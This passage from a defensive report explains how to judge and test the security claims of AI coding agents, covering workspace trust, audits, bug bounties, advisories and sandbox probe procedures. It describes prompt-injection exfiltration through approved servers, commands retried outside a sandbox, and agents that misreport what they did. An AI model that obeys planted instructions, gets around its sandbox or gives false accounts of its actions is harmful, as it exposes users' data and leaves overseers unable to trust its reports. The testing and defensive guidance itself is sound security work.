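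In some of the sandbox cases, the boundary held while the agent worked, but a trusted program outside it later acted on something the agent had written. The same risk exists in OpenAI's example, where the user's editor later runs altered workspace code. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises users to review files changed in its sandbox as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor. A claim about a sandbox should therefore cover what happens to its output.

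Plaskett writes that before he began, he found it hard to tell which attacks worked "by design" and which the vendor would fix because they crossed a boundary. Some Claude Code settings can name a script for the tool to run when it needs login credentials. If a cloned repository supplies such a setting, it is a vulnerability for the script to run before the user has trusted the folder, but once the user has trusted it they have accepted the risk, even though the script and the damage may be identical.

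He treated the kinds of behaviour that vendors had previously fixed as evidence of what they considered a boundary. This is a sensible way for a researcher to decide what to report, but it is less useful to a customer because it cannot reveal a boundary that the vendor should defend and has not yet defended.

A tool's security boundary can differ between components. Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which Anthropic had just announced, let the model write and run scripts. When Plaskett reviewed them, the scripts did not run in an operating-system sandbox, so the boundary was the approval prompt. A user who approved a workflow without opening the full script could allow commands she had never seen, even though no sandbox had failed.

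### Trust in an opened project

In Plaskett's account, users are generally responsible for the environment in which they run the agent. Vendors are responsible for protecting files outside the workspace and making sure that sandboxes and network controls work. Much of this division depends on workspace trust, the user's decision that the files in a folder are safe enough for the tool to work with. If an attacker's code runs before the user trusts the folder, the vendor has a vulnerability to fix. Once the user trusts the folder, the vendor accepts less responsibility for its contents.

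The tools differ in how they establish whether the user trusts a folder. The command-line versions of Claude Code and Cursor prompt the user on entering a new folder. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. Copilot's command-line version lets the user trust a folder for one session or permanently, and GitHub recommends the permanent option only for a location that will always be safe. That is hard to know about a shared repository, because colleagues and outside contributors keep adding to it, and permanent trust extends to files added after the user agreed.

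In Cursor's desktop app, workspace trust is off by default, and a folder counts as trusted as soon as the user opens it. Users can turn the prompt on, and organisations can require it. But Cursor says its restricted mode for untrusted folders breaks the AI features, so in practice a developer who wants the agent's help has to trust the folder. For untrusted repositories, Cursor recommends a basic text editor.

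The decision can also cover more than source files. In VS Code, MCP servers defined in a folder's configuration inherit the trust the user gives the folder. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* cautions that trust permits access or execution but "doesn't certify that every result or action is safe". Many users probably read the prompt instead as a question about whether the project looks harmless.

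Vendors and researchers have disagreed about what this consent excuses. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, the security company Wiz reported to Anthropic that edits could reach a different file from the one named in the approval prompt. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. According to the same article, Claude Code has resolved such files to their real location since version 2.1.173, though that change is not an admission that the report was in scope. Cursor, Amazon and Google received reports of the same kind of flaw, rated it high-severity or critical, and fixed it.

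Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers weaknesses that the company Forever Security found in the built-in browsers of five coding tools, some of which exposed files elsewhere on the developer's machine. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing workspace trust. Anthropic turned down a report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. Outsiders cannot tell from those dates whether the reports differed or whether Anthropic's reviewers judged similar reports differently.

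Forever's Gal Weizman argues that the trust prompt "provides zero protection to the user", because a coding tool is unusable without trust, so everyone agrees. "Zero" is too strong, since the prompt can protect someone who opens an unfamiliar repository only to look at it. His argument is stronger for people who want to use the agent on that repository, because they can't do so if they refuse.

### Does a disclaimer make the claim true?

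When a safeguard fails, the vendor can argue that its claim was still true because it had disclaimed the risk. This argument holds only if the vendor stated the disclaimer early enough, and where users would see it, and if the disclaimer covers the failure that occurred. To shift responsibility to the user as well, the claim must still have some practical value despite the disclaimer, and the user must have understood what she was accepting.

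Vendors have good reasons to limit what they promise. A coding agent has to run a project's code to be useful, and a malicious project can do harm even when a developer runs it by hand. No vendor can inspect every repository. If a vendor treated all harm from hostile projects as a defect in its product, it might have to block so many ordinary actions that developers would stop using the tool. Published limits also help users protect themselves. For example, someone who knows that hooks run outside Claude Code's sandbox can put the whole tool in a container.

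The three vendors differ in whether they stated a safeguard's limits in time and where users would see them. Anthropic did so for Claude Code's sandbox. At the start of the sandbox documentation, it explains that the sandbox covers only shell commands, which components are outside it, and that it doesn't support Windows natively. GitHub did less well, because it promised consistency in an overview but lists the exceptions in a long guide to settings. Cursor did worst with its statement about approval for terminal commands. That statement is still false, and only users who also read a newer description on another page will see the correction.

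The browser dispute is about whether the failure falls within the limit. A user who trusts a folder agrees to let the tool work with that folder, but Forever's reports concerned files elsewhere on the disk, which Plaskett counts as the vendor's responsibility. A vendor could reply that code from a trusted project can already read whatever its user can. That is a fair answer for a build script that the user chooses to run outside a sandbox, but it is much less convincing for a page in a built-in browser, because ordinary browsers do not let a local page read the user's other files.

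**Does the claim still have practical value?** A sandbox limited to shell commands still has substantial value, because it covers test runs, builds and package installation, which are a large part of what a coding agent does. Protection that applies only to untrusted folders is far less useful in Cursor, where the agent doesn't work in those folders. That claim may be true, but it offers almost nothing to someone who installed Cursor for its agent.

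Anthropic's reason for rejecting the Wiz report looks weakest on whether the user understood what she accepted. Her approval of an edit is informed only if the prompt identifies the file that will change. She can decide whether to trust a folder, but she has no control over how the harness describes an action to her. Anthropic's later change suggests that it could have provided the missing information, whatever it thought of the original report.

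A disclaimer can narrow a security claim enough to make it true and still leave the vendor responsible for a misleading prompt or an unsafe default. It does not reduce the danger. A developer using an agent on an unfamiliar repository should assume that the trust prompt will not protect her once she accepts it, and should run the whole tool in a virtual machine that holds none of her passwords or keys.

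## The evidence vendors offer, and what each kind supports

A customer who asks whether a coding agent could leak her company's code may receive an engineering article, a link to source code and an auditor's certificate. All three can be accurate without answering her question. An assurance case, which sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step of the argument, helps identify what is missing. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power use assurance cases to justify the belief that a system is safe.

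### An assurance case for one claim

Take the claim that a misled agent cannot send source code to an unapproved server. "Misled" means that a prompt injection has already redirected the agent, so the argument can't rely on the model's judgement. At least six statements have to be true:

| Step in the argument | Suitable evidence | Usual state |
|---|---|---|
| Every component that can send data goes through the network control | A list of the tool's components and how each one connects | Partly supported |
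| The control refuses servers that nobody has approved | Source code and test results | Partly supported |
| The agent cannot switch the control off or run a command outside it | A review of settings, exceptions and retries | Partly supported |
| The control is running on this machine with the right settings | A test on this machine | Unsupported |
| The installed version behaves like the version that someone examined | The same test after each update | Unsupported |
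| Nobody can use an approved server to pass the code on | A review of what each approved server lets people do | Unsupported |

No vendor can supply evidence about the state of a particular laptop, and an update may arrive long after the vendor's tests. The customer has to check the laptop and its updates herself.

The step about approved servers is easier to overlook. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with a list of permitted servers. The list included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. A third party then reported that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The network control allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". It added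 a second check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials.

The claim in the table was literally true during that incident, since the files went to an approved server. But the customer cares about who receives the code, so the claim ought to read "an unapproved recipient". That version is much harder to support, because someone has to consider every function of every permitted server, and Cursor's default list has nearly 100 host patterns.

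### Design descriptions

A design description explains which mechanism a vendor built and how it should work. For example, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, identifies the mechanisms that enforce the file and network limits. A tester can use this information to work out what to try and what result to expect.

In the same post, Anthropic also states that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", but describes no test of this. Seven months later, in its May 2026 post on containment, Anthropic explained that a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and that an injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead this process to run a command unconfined. "Fully isolated" was therefore too strong for the product as a whole, although it may have been a fair description of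 commands that stay inside the sandbox.

The May post is the better evidence of the two, largely because it reports Anthropic's own failures, which a company has little reason to invent. It also reports that the failures were in a network proxy Anthropic had written itself, while the virtual-machine software and operating-system features it had adopted from elsewhere proved dependable. A vendor's statement that its sandbox uses a well-tested component is therefore weaker support than it may seem, because the new code around that component also needs evidence.

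In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that, in its internal use, sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%", and both posts give this figure. It measures convenience, because the harness stops prompting for commands that run inside the sandbox whether or not the sandbox confines them. A sandbox with a serious hole could produce the same reduction. A looser boundary might even reduce prompts further, because Claude Code also prompts the user when a command tries to reach something outside the sandbox.

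Anthropic's wording makes it easy to mistake the 84% figure for a measure of containment, though Anthropic does not say it is one. The 2025 post uses the word "safely" in the same sentence as the figure. The 2026 post puts the figure next to the statement that the boundary is auditable, and omits that the figure came from internal use. Neither post gives the number of users or the period covered.

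The figure does bear indirectly on safety. Users approve nearly every prompt, and they may read prompts more carefully if they see fewer of them, but a count of prompts cannot show whether they do. A containment figure would instead measure the share of all attempts to cross the boundary, including deliberate ones, that the sandbox refused.

### Published source code

OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex. Anthropic publishes the code of its sandbox, though not of Claude Code as a whole, and on that basis says the boundary is auditable. "Auditable" means that somebody could audit the code, so a customer still has to find out whether anybody has done so.

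The July 2026 study by Barbaste and colleagues is the broadest reading of such code so far. Its comparison of eleven harnesses found large differences in how they isolate the commands they run:

| Isolation | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Built in, but the user has to turn it on | Claude Code |
| Provided by a container or other environment that the operator selects | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
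| None built in | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Barbaste and colleagues' larger sample suggests that a harness's size does not explain whether it has a built-in sandbox. They had raised the question in an earlier edition because the two largest harnesses were also the two with built-in sandboxes for all three operating systems. Hermes is also among the largest, with about 642,000 lines of code, but has no isolation when it runs directly on the user's machine. Its developers worked on defenses against planted instructions and on a short list of destructive commands that Hermes blocks even in the mode that skips approval. Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose, and argue in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

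Source code can also show that a term is misleading. OpenCode's code uses "sandbox" for a Git worktree, which is a second working copy of a project. A worktree keeps two lines of work apart, but a command run in one copy can still reach the rest of the machine. A customer who saw "sandbox" in a list of features would probably expect much stronger isolation.

Important details, such as what happens when a safeguard breaks, rarely appear on product pages. Codex's approval reviewer fails closed, so the harness refuses the action if the reviewer times out or returns an unreadable answer. OpenHands combines several risk analysers and treats a broken one as if it had reported high risk. Codex also lets users who write a policy rule include examples of commands that the rule should and should not match. The harness tests the rule against these examples when it loads the file, so users learn of some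 mistakes before the rule is needed.

The study also shows the limits of this evidence. Barbaste and colleagues read the safeguards without attacking them, so the study supports claims about how a harness is designed to work, but is much weaker evidence of how well it works. For Claude Code they relied on a copy of the source that had circulated in March 2026. The product had reached version 2.1.206 by July and may differ from that copy. Readers of code also make mistakes, and the July edition corrects the April edition, which named the wrong language for Codex's policy rules. Products change too. In April the study contrasted Codex with Claude Code because Codex had no model that reviews approvals, but by July Codex had one.

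Access to the code can also end. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open, then moved its consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, whose source it has not published.

### System cards

A system card, which an AI developer publishes alongside a model, reports results from tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. For coding agents, the relevant results are usually about prompt injection. According to Anthropic's May post, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

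Such figures support none of the six steps in the assurance case above, because the claim assumes that the attack on the model has already succeeded. They help to estimate how often the network control will have to act. They also describe a model under test conditions, whereas a customer runs it in a particular harness with her own files and connected services.

Some vendors publish cards for products. GitHub's card for Copilot's agents states that all actions of the command-line tool "require explicit permission prompts". This claim is closer to what a customer needs, and a single action without a prompt would refute it. The customer would have to test it in each mode, however, because the tool has an "autopilot" mode, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

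### What an auditor examines

Before buying, many companies ask a supplier for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier's management describes its system and asserts that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. A control can be anything from encryption to a staff policy. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on management's assertion, as the Journal of Accountancy explains.

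Vendors of coding tools mostly share their SOC 2 reports only with customers, but METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is public. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the report covers the production platform on which it runs those evaluations. It excludes developer sandboxes, non-production accounts and the services of Amazon, which hosts the platform. METR was responsible for describing the system, selecting the applicable criteria and stating the controls, which include background checks on new employees, quarterly access reviews and critical security patches within three days.

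METR's report is a Type I report, which covers the design of controls on a single date, here 1 August 2025. The auditor concluded that the controls would meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". A Type I opinion therefore assumes that the controls work, which is what a customer most wants to know.

A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, which is called operating effectiveness. For example, the *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026) from QuesTek, a company with a digital platform for materials design, covers the twelve months to 28 February 2026 and has a section on tests of controls. The auditor does fieldwork on a sample of days across the period rather than watching continuously, according to *What is a SOC 2 Audit?* by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice.

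Vendors often also hold certificates for two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 27001 covers a company's information security management system, which is the set of policies and procedures it uses to identify and deal with security risks. ISO 42001 covers how a company manages the development and use of AI. ISO does not issue the certificates itself. The company defines the scope of the audit, and a separate certification body checks documents, records and practice within that scope. Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, for example, was issued by Schellman, an audit company accredited for this work. An ISO 42001 certificate does not show that a particular agent behaves safely.

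### Why a valid report may not have tested the sandbox

Suppose one of a vendor's listed controls is that a second engineer must approve every change to its code. The auditor picks some changes from the audit period, finds an approval for each, and reports that the control worked. One of those approved changes may have broken the sandbox's network limit. The report would still be valid, because the auditor tested the approval procedure and wasn't asked to test the sandbox.

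A SOC 2 report also usually covers the service that the vendor operates, whereas a local coding tool's sandbox runs on the customer's computer, with the customer's settings. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), for example, covers Claude for Enterprise, which includes Claude Code, and describes the service as hosted within Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". That environment receives the customer's requests and runs the model, but the commands that Claude Code starts on a developer's laptop run outside it. The certificate is valid until April 2029, and the laptop will probably receive hundreds of updates before then.

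A SOC 2 report could cover the sandbox. The vendor might list a control that requires it to test, before each release, that the sandbox blocks writes outside the project, and the auditor could then examine a sample of releases. A customer who obtains the full report should look for such a control in the section on controls and tests, and check whether the system description includes the program on the developer's machine. She should also check which controls the report expects the customer to operate, such as turning on a sandbox that is off by default.

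### What the main vendors' reports cover

The four main vendors all have SOC 2 Type II reports. The details come from OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) and *Trust Portal* for Codex, an Anthropic help page for Claude Code, Cursor's *Security* for Cursor, and ConductAtlas's copy of GitHub's Trust Center for Copilot.

| Product | SOC 2 Type II | ISO certificates | What a customer should check |
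|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | July 2025 to June 2026 | 27001, and 27701 for privacy | Which of Codex's controls the auditor tested |
| Claude Code | Yes, for commercial products | 27001 and 42001 | Whether each developer's login belongs to a commercial plan |
| Cursor | Yes | 27001 and 42001 | Whether the controls include the sandbox |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes | 27001 and 42001 | Whether the period includes the local sandbox |

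OpenAI's report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, and only customers with an account can read it. The public list confirms that Codex is in scope but does not identify the controls. OpenAI's pages are also inconsistent about whether its ISO 27001 certificate covers Codex. The July 2026 list includes Codex, but elsewhere OpenAI names only its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The certificate itself should show whether Codex is covered.

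Anthropic's help page refers users of consumer plans, including those who use Claude Code, to a separate article. Two developers can therefore both run Claude Code while only one uses a service that the certificates cover.

An audit report supports claims only about the features and dates it covers. GitHub (2024) published a Type I report for Copilot Business that covered code completion in the editor, and chat in the editor, on the command line and on mobile devices. That December, GitHub (2024) announced the first Type II report, which covered April to September 2024. In mid-2026, the Trust Center also offered a letter for December 2025 to bridge a gap after the audited period. Such a letter is normally the company's own statement that nothing important has changed, without new tests by an auditor. GitHub announced consistent isolation across operating systems in June 2026, so these documents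 are too old to support that claim.

Writing for Cursor in August 2026, Moras acknowledged in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that existing certifications reveal a lot about data protection but "do less to evaluate how an agent itself behaves". AIUC-1 is a newer standard that combines an audit by Schellman with attacks on the product, repeated at least every quarter. The tests covered Cursor's rules, hooks and Auto-review, and Cursor reports that it passed.

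This testing is more relevant to an agent's safeguards than a SOC 2 report, and repeating it quarterly suits a product that changes so often. But Moras does not name the sandbox among the safeguards tested. The testers also used a "representative enterprise configuration", which may be stricter than an individual developer's defaults. Customers can check both points in the detailed results, which are available through Cursor's trust portal.

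### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outside researchers who report security flaws. OpenAI runs a public programme with rewards that depend on severity, and promises not to pursue researchers who test in good faith. Anthropic runs private programmes for flaws in its models and software.

A valid bug bounty report is strong evidence that a safeguard had a flaw, since the researcher usually has to demonstrate it. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because it could mean either that many skilled people looked and found nothing or that few people looked because the rewards were low. When a vendor declines reports about folders the user has trusted, as Anthropic and Microsoft have done, the number of accepted reports also excludes flaws that a customer might care about. A vendor that wants its bounty to count as evidence could publish how many researchers took part,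 what they were allowed to attack and how many reports it rejected.

### Security advisories

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and identifies the affected versions and the fix. In April 2026 Google published one with the maximum severity score of 10.0 for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. The text is in OSV, a public vulnerability database, as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

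Some projects run Gemini CLI automatically, for example to sort bug reports from the public. Because this input is untrusted, Google recommended giving the agent a strict list of permitted commands. But in the mode that approves every action automatically, the harness ignored the detailed entries in that list and could run commands the operator had never permitted. Older versions also trusted the project folder automatically when no person was present, so a hostile folder could supply its own configuration. Google corrected both faults in version 0.39.1, which applies the list in that mode and requires explicit trust before loading a folder's configuration.

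An auditor who read the operator's settings before April would have found a correct list and might have recorded the restriction as in place. The auditor would have had to try running a forbidden command, in the mode the project used, to discover that the harness wasn't enforcing it. Gemini CLI's source code was public the whole time, but that alone did not prevent the fault.

The most useful part of an advisory for a customer is the version number. The automated workflow downloads the latest Gemini CLI by default, but a project that had pinned an older version stayed exposed until someone changed it. The advisory also warns that some workflows may fail silently after the update because they had relied on commands that weren't on their lists of allowed commands. It doesn't establish how long the restriction had been ineffective, because it gives no starting version and treats all earlier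 versions as affected. A fix for one fault also isn't evidence that the rest of the safeguard works.

### Does paying per finding hide a structural weakness?

Google's advisory credits two researchers, including Elad Meged of Novee Security, which sells automated security testing. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged argues that bounties can give a false impression. He reported several rounds of flaws in the automated version of Claude Code that projects run on GitHub. Anthropic paid him and fixed each flaw, but he kept finding new ones in the same part of the design.

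Meged attributes the flaws to a shared cause. The harness classifies an action as safe at one stage, and later stages rely on that classification without checking whether it still applies. For example, reading a file may be harmless until another part of the workflow publishes the output. Meged says that when a vendor pays for each flaw separately, it signals that the matter is closed while the underlying exposure remains. He prefers Google's description of its changes as an "Update to the Trust Model" because it identifies the design as the problem. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith and thinks it was right to pay.

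Anthropic's experience with another group of flaws gives some support to the other side. Between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. Anthropic recognised the common cause and each time made the same kind of change, making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading a project's configuration. It then published the lesson for other developers. Separate reports can evidently lead a vendor to a structural fix. Meged's report, which reached Google through a programme that pays for findings, also led to one.

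Still, Anthropic needed three reports and fixed each in a similar way, which suggests that the first fix did not cover the whole problem. Meged is probably right that a run of paid and closed reports proves little about the design, but the payments themselves seem a minor cause. It matters more whether someone at the vendor compares the reports and looks for a shared fault. Customers can do part of this by grouping published advisories by cause, as Plaskett did for three tools. If a new advisory falls into an old group, the earlier fix was probably too narrow, and the customer should test that safeguard again even after installing the update.

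## Testing whether a boundary holds

If an operator of Gemini CLI had tried to run a forbidden command, she could have discovered within minutes that the harness was not enforcing her list. Such an attempt is a probe, a harmless action that tests whether a control blocks it. Probes work best on fixed boundaries such as sandboxes and deny rules, which should respond the same way every time.

A coding tool may claim that shell commands cannot write outside the project or reach unapproved hosts. NVIDIA's red team considers both limits mandatory for coding agents. To test them, a tester needs only a marker file (a small text file containing a recognisable word) and a domain they own.

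### A procedure for one claim

1. Write down the claim, the product's version, the operating system and the settings in force, and decide which result would contradict the claim. A tester who decides afterwards can explain away almost anything.
2. Perform the action without the safeguard and confirm that it succeeds. If ordinary file permissions or an office firewall would have stopped it anyway, a later refusal reveals nothing about the sandbox.
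3. Turn the safeguard on and ask the agent to perform the action with its own tool. A command that the user types may take a different route through the harness.
4. Look for the result from outside the agent, in a separate terminal or in the log of the tester's own server.
5. Find out what stopped the action. It could be the model, the harness or the operating system, and only a refusal by the sandbox itself is evidence about the sandbox.
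6. Confirm that permitted actions still succeed. A sandbox that cannot start may make every command fail, and it would then pass any test that looks only for refusals.
7. Repeat the test for each tool, platform and version that the claim covers.

Researchers who study coding agents take similar precautions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) probed every sandbox before letting an agent into it. They attempted forbidden actions directly, tried to get around the limits, and checked that permitted actions still worked. If a required probe failed, they discarded the sandbox and started a fresh one. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) compared several macOS sandboxes, including his own. To limit his bias, he fixed the criteria for a pass in advance and gave each sandbox a fresh copy of the same test directory.

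### The test in Claude Code

Suppose the tester uses Claude Code 2.1.285 or later on Linux, in Manual mode with the sandbox on. She turns on strict sandbox mode, which stops the model from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. She also turns on the strict allowlist, so the network proxy refuses unlisted hosts without prompting her. She excludes no commands from the sandbox and leaves her own domain off the allowlist. She selects the sandbox's auto-allow option, so the harness runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, and a refusal is more likely to come from the sandbox.

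The marker needs to go in an ordinary directory outside the project where the tester can normally write. The sandbox also permits writes to a temporary directory and to any directories she has added, so a marker there would appear even if the sandbox worked. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* listed only the working directory as writable by default, so a tester who relied on it today and chose the temporary directory would report a fault that doesn't exist.

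Her domain should point to a server on the public internet. Since version 2.1.284, Anthropic's proxy has refused names that resolve only to the user's own machine, even if they are on the allowlist, so it could refuse a test server on her laptop because of its address rather than the rule she is testing. Requesting a differently named page in each run lets her match the server's log entries to her probes.

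| Where | Probe | Expected result | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terminal | Write the marker outside the project and request a page from the server | The file and the log entry appear | Something other than the sandbox blocks the action; choose another directory or network |
| Agent, sandbox off | The same two actions | Both appear once the user approves | The model or a permission rule is stopping the action |
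| Agent, sandbox on | Write the marker inside the project | The file appears | The sandbox may not be starting properly, so refusals mean little |
| Agent, sandbox on | Write the marker outside the project | An error and no file | The sandbox is off, an exception applies, or the claim is false |
| Agent, sandbox on | Run a project script that attempts the same write | An error and no file | The limit does not extend to programs that a command starts |
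| Agent, sandbox on | Request a page from the server | An error and no log entry | A setting permits the host, or the claim is false |
| Agent, sandbox on | Connect with a program that ignores proxy settings | An error and no log entry | The network limit depends on the program's cooperation |
| Agent, sandbox on, domain added to the allowlist | Request a page from the server | The log entry appears | Something other than the allowlist is blocking the connection |

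The probe with a program that ignores proxy settings checks for a common weakness in network limits. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for how strongly a sandbox enforces a limit. Level 1 is "cooperative" enforcement, which a program can ignore. One example is a setting that directs programs to send their traffic through a proxy. Claude Code uses such settings too, but a sandboxed command has no direct route to the network, so a program that ignores them cannot connect even to approved hosts. The last probe in the table therefore needs a program that uses the proxy, such as curl.

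NVIDIA also considers it mandatory to block writes to configuration files, including those inside the project. In Claude Code, the tester can ask for a marker file in the project's `.claude/skills` directory, where the sandbox blocks writes even though the rest of the project is writable. She should check for her recognisable word as well as the file's existence, because on Linux the sandbox temporarily creates empty files at some protected paths, and they remain if something kills the session before it can clean up.

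The network probe's result can depend on the permission mode. With the strict allowlist off, Manual mode prompts the user about a new host, while auto mode sends the classifier the command and the hosts the command needs. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, a sandboxed command can reach any host not explicitly denied, unless the strict allowlist or an administrator's equivalent is on. A pass in Manual mode is therefore weak evidence that the boundary holds for a team that uses another mode, so the tester should repeat the probe with the team's own mode and settings.

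### Anthropic's self-check

Anthropic documents a shorter check for Claude Code. The user asks Claude to run a few commands, one of which tries to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the user's home directory. If Claude offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the user should decline. If the file appears and the sandbox isn't set to allow writes to the home directory, Anthropic tells the user to delete the file, then run `/sandbox` to check that the sandbox is on and its required software is installed.

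This check is unreliable if the user types the commands herself. Claude Code lets users enter shell commands directly at a prompt marked by an exclamation mark, but Anthropic warns that those commands usually run outside the sandbox. A user who ran the check there and saw the file appear might conclude that the sandbox was broken when she hadn't tested it. Before version 2.1.260, strict sandbox mode did confine commands typed there, so the same check can give different results on two machines.

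The self-check is quick and a sensible habit after installation. Anyone who has to convince an auditor should also do the control runs in an ordinary terminal and with the sandbox off.

### Finding out what stopped the action

If the marker does not appear, the tester can find out why by comparing the session record with what she sees outside the session.

| In the session | Outside the agent | Meaning |
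|---|---|---|
| The model declined and requested no command | Nothing | No evidence about the sandbox |
| The harness blocked the command before it ran | Nothing | A permission rule, a classifier or the user stopped it; the sandbox had nothing to do |
| The command ran and failed with a file or network error | Nothing | The sandbox refused, provided the control runs succeeded |
| The command failed, then ran again outside the sandbox | Marker or log entry | The sandbox refused the first attempt, but the retry got through |
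| The command reported success | Nothing | The effect may be somewhere she did not look, such as a container's own file system |
| The command reported success | Marker or log entry | The boundary did not apply |

Error messages can help show whether a boundary held, but the same message can have different causes. A refused write typically produces "Operation not permitted" on macOS and "Read-only file system" on Linux. But "Operation not permitted" also appears when bubblewrap, the program that enforces Claude Code's file limits on Linux, fails to start inside some containers. Every sandboxed command then fails, and the tester will notice only if she also tries a write inside the project. In Manual mode, a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" means the command is about to run outside the sandbox.

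Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute for this comparison. Plaskett found that a model may list tools it does not have, and Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his data. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied differences between what agents say and the effects of their actions on a larger scale, in agents that handle files, email and databases as well as code.

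One study used 600 synthetic attack cases, 100 for each of six kinds, such as instructions planted in a document or false entries in the agent's memory. Five models answered every case under four sets of instructions, which ranged from no added safety rules to a long list of them. Another model judged whether each of the resulting 12,000 text answers went along with the attack. In separate runs, the five models had working tools in a sandbox, and a program checked whether they had caused harm, for example by changing a file or a database.

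The sandbox runs produced 347 harms, of which 291 (83.9%) matched a text answer that had passed the judge. The text and the actions came from separate calls to the model, with different prompts and tools, so this figure does not prove that models say one thing and do another. For the same reason, Tian and colleagues caution against treating it as a count of the judge's mistakes.

The figure is also about what chance would produce. The judge passed 84.7% of all the text answers, so about that share of the harms would occur in cases that passed even if verdicts and harms were unrelated. Harm occurred in 2.9% of the cases that passed and 3.1% of those that failed. Across the whole panel, the judge's verdict on a model's text answer was almost useless for predicting whether the same case would end in harm in the sandbox. The study did not measure how often agents misreport actions they have just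 taken, but its results are a good reason to check files and logs directly.

### Test commands for Codex and claude-sandbox

If the model declines a probe, the tester can explain that the file is a harmless marker and ask again. With Codex, she can also run the probe without the model. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI codex sandbox Subcommand* (2026), `codex sandbox` runs any command under the same operating-system restrictions as an agent session. She gives it the platform's name and the command, so she can reuse the same marker and domain.

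Any refusal then comes from the operating system or from the command itself. The tester should note which permission profile she used. OpenAI's Codex has three built-in profiles, and the full-access one removes the sandbox's restrictions, so a write outside the project would succeed by design. She also needs to run the probe in a real session, because the subcommand doesn't show whether the session uses the same profile or lets a command leave the sandbox after an approval. Anthropic's separate sandbox package can also wrap a single command, and it has the same limitation.

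Some sandboxes include their own test. The third-party tool claude-sandbox puts the Claude Code process itself inside a boundary, and its `/verify-sandbox` command checks that the boundary is in place. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes two phases, the second of which uses probes that vary from run to run. The command labels each of these probes "blocked", "escaped" or "inconclusive". It returns an error code if any first-phase check fails or any probe escapes, so a team can run it automatically with its other software tests.

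The "inconclusive" label is also useful in manual tests. It covers probes that the model declined or that timed out, which a tester with only two labels would probably record as passes. Probes that vary between runs may find problems a fixed list would miss, but comparing two versions of a product requires repeating exactly the same probes.

### When the sandbox cannot start

A sandbox can stop working because of a change elsewhere on the machine, such as the removal of a package it needs. A safeguard fails closed if its failure stops the tool, and fails open if the tool continues without it. Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default, but if `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` is set to true, Claude Code exits at startup when the sandbox can't run.

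To test this, the tester can use a disposable Linux virtual machine without bubblewrap:

1. With the sandbox enabled and the exit setting off, she asks Claude to write the marker outside the project. The file should appear, which confirms that the sandbox fails open.
2. She turns the exit setting on and restarts Claude Code. It should exit before she can make a request.
3. She installs bubblewrap, restarts Claude Code and repeats the ordinary probes, which should now give the results in the first table.

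The restart matters because Claude Code checks for the required software only at startup. On macOS the tester has no package to remove, because the sandbox uses a feature of the operating system. The sandbox is never available on native Windows, so the tester can use any Windows machine for the first two steps.

Bubblewrap may also fail to start even when it is installed, as happens in some containers. Sandboxed commands then fail, which is safe in itself, but the model may offer to rerun them outside the sandbox. An organisation that requires the sandbox therefore needs two settings, one that makes Claude Code exit if required software is missing and one that turns off retries outside the sandbox. The tester should try both failures, with the software missing and with bubblewrap installed but unable to start.

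On Linux, according to OpenAI, Codex looks for bubblewrap and falls back to a bundled helper if it finds none. The helper needs a kernel feature that some Linux distributions restrict, and Codex displays a startup warning if the helper cannot use it. In an unattended run, a warning is a weaker safeguard than an exit because nobody may be there to read it. OpenAI does not say, where it describes the warning, whether commands then run unprotected, so the tester should repeat the write probe on a machine that shows the warning.

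### Whether a repository can loosen an administrator's setting

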